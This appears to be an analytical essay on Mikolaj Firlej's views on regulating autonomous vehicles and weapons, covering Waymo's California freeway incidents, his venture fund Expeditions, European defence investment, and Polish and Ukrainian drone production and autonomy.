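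The typology doesn't include police officers, although drivers are supposed to obey an officer who is holding back traffic. Waymo had worked with the California Highway Patrol on protocols for freeway driving, but one of its cars still tried to get past a traffic break. For a driverless car, it is at least as important that someone outside with legal authority can stop it as that there is a stop button inside.

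Permits did work as a control. The DMV restricted Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems. California had already used this power against Waymo's former competitor Cruise, which lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly.

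Firlej and Taeihagh classify permits as control by design, alongside testing and data recorders. In November the DMV used a permit more like an override. Its order came six days later, far too late to help anyone on Route 101, but it applied to every Waymo car in the state at once. That matters because cars from one company can share a flaw, as the three in the same closure apparently did.

The order also limited where the cars could drive without changing how they drove. Another state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), had tied its August approval of Waymo's passenger safety plan to an expanded operating area and a particular vehicle. Such limits resemble a commander's decision about where to send a weapon, which is also hard to place in the typology. However, they apply only within the state, and Waymo itself decided on the November pause in Phoenix.

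Regulators now have more information than the article describes. In 2018 the federal government asked companies for voluntary safety reports, but it now requires them to report crashes. The California State Assembly counted 927 reports in twelve months.

The evidence so far suggests the Department of Transportation was right that a car can be safe without a human driver, at least on city streets. But the freeway incidents support what Firlej and Taeihagh wrote about testing. The incidents involved closed roads and police directions, and none posed a moral dilemma. A compulsory vision test that included closure signs and cones would have been more useful here than an ethical code.

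### Financial services

Searches in English and Polish found no text by Firlej on AI in finance, and the publication list that Firlej last updated in March 2023 contains none. The closest items are two 2020 pieces, one of them in the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita*, on impact investing, which seeks social benefits as well as profit. Firlej also mentions past work in Swiss wealth-management software in a biography, but this is not evidence of his views on regulation.

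## Drone warfare and European defence technology

Firlej's work in finance is venture capital, and in recent years he has spoken publicly mostly as an investor in defence companies. He explained his views most fully in an interview that Biggs wrote up in October 2025 for Resilience Media, a defence technology publication. Some partners at Expeditions have personally invested in Resilience Media, according to a note in Lunden's *Expeditions closes its latest fund at €197M, smashing through its original target* (2026). The publication states that this does not affect which stories it picks, but it is still a friendly venue for him.

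### How Expeditions works

Firlej is a general partner at Expeditions, a venture capital firm that uses outside investors' money to buy shares in young companies and aims to sell them later for much more. Its first fund backed 40 companies, including the Ukrainian-British group UForce and the Estonian missile company Frankenburg Technologies. The firm also invested in the drone maker Orqa, according to Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised it. Firlej's role gives him a financial interest in European defence spending.

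He told Lunden that he originally planned to cap the second fund at €75 million. By September 2025 it had raised over €100 million and was expected to reach €150 million by the end of the year, according to Resilience Media's *Warsaw-Based VC Expeditions on Track to Raise €150 Million for Fund II* (2025). The fund closed in July 2026 at €197 million, including €25 million from the British arms maker BAE Systems, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *BAE-backed Expeditions raises €197M fund for European defence startups*. The Polish Development Fund (PFR), a state institution, had put in €30 million, according to Głowacka (2026) in *Fundusz VC Expeditions II zebrał dwa razy więcej niż zakładano*.

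Expeditions plans to invest in up to 40 early-stage companies. Firlej has set aside at least half of the money for later investments in companies the firm already backs, at up to €20 million each. That leaves at most €98.5 million for first investments, or about €2.5 million per company if there are 40. This would pay for a prototype and a small team, but a company that needs a factory would depend on a later investment.

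Expeditions also says its first fund ranks in the top 0.01% of venture funds worldwide, citing data from the investment firm Cambridge Associates. That would make it the best of 10,000 funds, which is hard to assess without knowing the comparison group. The fund is only about five years old, so much of its gain is probably unrealised.

### The five-year gap

In the interview, Firlej dated the start of the American defence technology boom to between 2016 and 2018 and put Europe about five years behind. He founded Expeditions in 2021, which fits that estimate. Investment in European defence technology has grown quickly since then. The NATO Innovation Fund reports that European defence, security and resilience start-ups raised a record $8.7 billion in 2025. Resilience Media reports that UForce raised $700 million in November 2026.

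The five-year gap Firlej describes is plausible for venture capital, but it would be a poor guide to who builds the best drones. Ukraine is in Europe, and *Poland announces plans for drone armada to be developed with Ukrainian expertise* (Notes from Poland, 2026) describes how other countries have sought its drone expertise during the conflict in the Middle East.

He also thinks people feel more urgency the closer they are to the enemy. Western funds used to invest in Eastern Europe from London, whereas Expeditions started in Warsaw and invests outwards from there.

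Poland only partly supports this idea. Its defence budget is 4.8% of GDP, the highest share in NATO, so being close to Russia has clearly made it spend more. But some analysts complain that the government bought tanks, fighter jets and howitzers while neglecting defences against cheap drones. According to Notes from Poland, the main anti-drone agreements came in early 2026, months after about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace.

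### Dual use, veterans and large contractors

Firlej criticises the "dual use" label because founders with a civilian product often use the current interest in defence to approach military customers, even when this doesn't suit their business. For example, a company that sells crop-spraying drones might have dealers, prices and support staff suited to farmers, while an army wants encrypted radio links and new software every time the enemy changes its jamming. A small company that tries to serve both may serve them both badly.

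His own fund has benefited from the "dual-use" label. RUSI describes it as an investor in dual-use companies, and PFR's €30 million came through a programme for technologies with dual-use potential. This may be consistent with his criticism, because he objects to companies that add a military use as an afterthought, not to dual-use technology itself. By July 2026 he was talking about "defence-first companies", and he thought the biggest change between his two funds was that institutional investors had become willing to back them.

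PFR's *Manufacturing capacity of Polish startups specializing in unmanned vehicles* (2025), a survey of 26 products from 13 dual-use suppliers, offers some evidence against Firlej's view. It found that some of these companies mainly needed orders to expand production. The army's buying habits may therefore hold them back more than their business models do. Civilian sales could even keep a drone maker in business until the army decides whether to buy.

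Firlej also wants to bring together intelligence and special operations veterans, from Britain for example, and AI engineers who have never worked on defence. He believes Europe lacks teams that combine the two. Expeditions tries to introduce the two groups and sometimes helps them start a company.

Research from Ukraine supports part of this. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) conducted interviews there and stressed the importance of "the crew", a network of soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools. A dispute between Poland and Ukraine is also consistent with it. A Polish deputy defence minister complained that Ukraine had refused to hand over its drone technology, and the head of a Ukrainian manufacturers' association replied that a one-time transfer isn't possible (Pryshchepa, 2026, *A one-time transfer of drone technology from Ukraine is not possible*). Hiring people makes sense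 if much of the knowledge is in their heads.

But it matters which people are involved. The Ukrainian crew is much broader than Firlej's pairing, and a British veteran who last fought in Afghanistan may know less about jamming than a 23-year-old drone pilot from Kharkiv. According to PFR, some Polish drone makers already employ people with combat experience from Ukraine.

Firlej thinks most primes, the large contractors that dominate the industry, have failed to adjust, which leaves room for newcomers. He acknowledged that some were starting to work with small companies or invest in funds. BAE has since invested in his fund, and in March 2026 the Polish state arms group PGZ agreed to set up a plant with Frankenburg to make up to 10,000 cheap anti-drone missiles a year. The primes are evidently adjusting somewhat by paying start-ups, roughly as he would have predicted.

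Firlej's model of growth is the Polish company WB Electronics, which spent years supplying the big state contractor, then won direct contracts and became a major contractor itself. He hopes to build a repeatable system for producing such companies in Central Europe. One success can't show that the path is repeatable, though, and PFR mentions frequent bankruptcies among Polish drone makers. It would help to know how many suppliers tried the same thing and failed.

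FlyFocus, a smaller Polish drone maker founded in 2017, funded itself for eight years and won direct military contracts before raising €4.5 million from investors (Biggs, 2026, *Poland-based FlyFocus raises €4.5 million to build European UAVs*). Firlej would presumably argue that earlier investment might have shortened those eight years, but FlyFocus won its army contracts without a venture fund.

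### What Firlej has said about drones

Searches in English and Polish found only one direct remark by Firlej on drones. In July 2026 he told Lunden that the "first investment wave" in European defence technology was about battlefield weapons, such as drones, air defence and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving at a target. He expects the next wave to go to supply chains and to gaps such as intelligence gathering and data fusion (merging information from many sensors).

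This is a forecast about investment. It does not establish how far Firlej thinks armies should rely on drones, or how much a drone should do without a person. In a statement published by the NATO Innovation Fund, he says he wants Europe to support founders who can deploy "in weeks or months, not years". The stronger statement directly below it, that autonomous systems are "fundamental to security", is by his co-founder, Stanislaw Kastory.

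In *It is Time for the UK to Regulate AI Use*, the only article of his found for RUSI, Firlej (2023) urged Britain to follow the American lead on regulation. He considered the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 an improvement because it dealt with AI and required a more detailed review before a weapon enters service. Escher (2026) reported in *Mikolaj Firlej, Aleksander Mokrzycki, and Patrick Schneider-Sikorsky to speak at Resilience Conference* that he was due to speak in Warsaw on 15 April 2026, but no published account of his remarks was found.

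Speed and detailed review can conflict. PFR warns that AI-controlled drones carry a considerable risk of attacking the wrong target, especially early in development. People may tolerate this risk in wartime, but PFR doubts that Poles would accept a drone leaving a training ground and attacking a civilian off-road vehicle because the vehicle was dark green.

Since 2025, Poland's defence ministry has been able to buy drones outside the public procurement law, but only if the armed forces have tested and recommended them and the minister agrees. The rule speeds up the paperwork and keeps the testing. This makes it better than the American emergency waiver, which, as Firlej and Taeihagh read it, let officials skip the tests.

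### How autonomous Ukraine's drones are

Drones have become the Ukrainian army's main strike weapon at the front, according to OSW (2025), a Warsaw research institute. Matthew Savill, RUSI's director of military science, argued in *Killer drones are changing war and may soon think for themselves* (RUSI, 2025) that the ability to spot and kill is overtaking the ability to manoeuvre. An army without enough drones, or without defences against them, may find it hard to move.

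Drones can be important without being autonomous. Individual autonomy was evidently still an unsolved problem in late 2023, when a Ukrainian entrepreneur founded The Fourth Law. He told Resilience Media he thought the most useful thing he could do was to "solve individual autonomy for drones".

The Wasper-1 is a newer, partly autonomous small strike drone that the company Orbotix makes in Poland and has tested in Ukraine. The operator selects a target by hand from the camera picture. Software then tracks the target, and once the operator has switched on attack mode, the drone needs no further signal from her. This is useful because jamming often cuts the radio link.

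A drone used like this isn't an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because a person selected the target. But Firlej and Taeihagh would also ask who can intervene afterwards. The Wasper-1 flies at 70 km/h, so if jamming cuts the link one kilometre from the target, nobody can call the drone off for the last 51 seconds. That is long enough for an ambulance to pull up beside the target. One product isn't evidence of what most units at the front use, but it suggests that operators may in practice lose the ability to override drones well before drones choose their own targets.

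There is also a case against relying too heavily on drones. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, a podcast commentator attributes Ukraine's improved position partly to better use of drones, but much more to combining them with infantry and artillery. OSW adds that drones often made up for shortages of shells and air defence. Using drones because shells are scarce doesn't show that drones are better than shells. Poland's howitzers may therefore be less of a mistake than the critics think, provided it also buys drones.

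### Poland's drone plans and production

In April 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, announced a "drone armada" that would combine Polish and European money with Ukrainian expertise, but gave no details of the financing. In July, Interia Biznes' *26 mld zł na polskie Shahedy* (2026) put the funding for Polish drones at 26 billion zloty. But at the end of October, Euronews' *Dronowa potęga na papierze. Polska wciąż produkuje za mało* (2026) described Poland as a drone power only on paper, still producing too few drones.

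The makers of the 12 aerial drones in PFR's survey reported a combined capacity of roughly 1,350 a month, but a single reconnaissance drone accounts for 1,000 of these. Orbotix can make 150 Wasper-1s a month. PFR didn't check the numbers. It also left out WB Electronics and PGZ, so Poland's total capacity is higher.

PFR doesn't think Poland should try to match Ukraine's growth in peacetime. It expects orders to improve the products and build a base that can expand output in a crisis. This restraint is sensible, since stockpiled drones could become useless as soon as the enemy changes its jamming. Firlej's emphasis on fast deployment fits this approach, because a country that can make drones in weeks needs to store fewer of them.

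The army has started ordering drones. On 3 December 2026 it signed four contracts for about 3,000 of them, worth some 130 million zloty, with FlyFocus among the sellers, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Do Wojska Polskiego ma trafić 3 tys. dronów* (2026). That is only half a percent of the 26 billion, and the average price of about 43,000 zloty suggests mostly small drones. But the makers have to deliver them all by the end of the year, and if they do, "weeks or months" will look realistic, at least for small drones that companies already know how to build.
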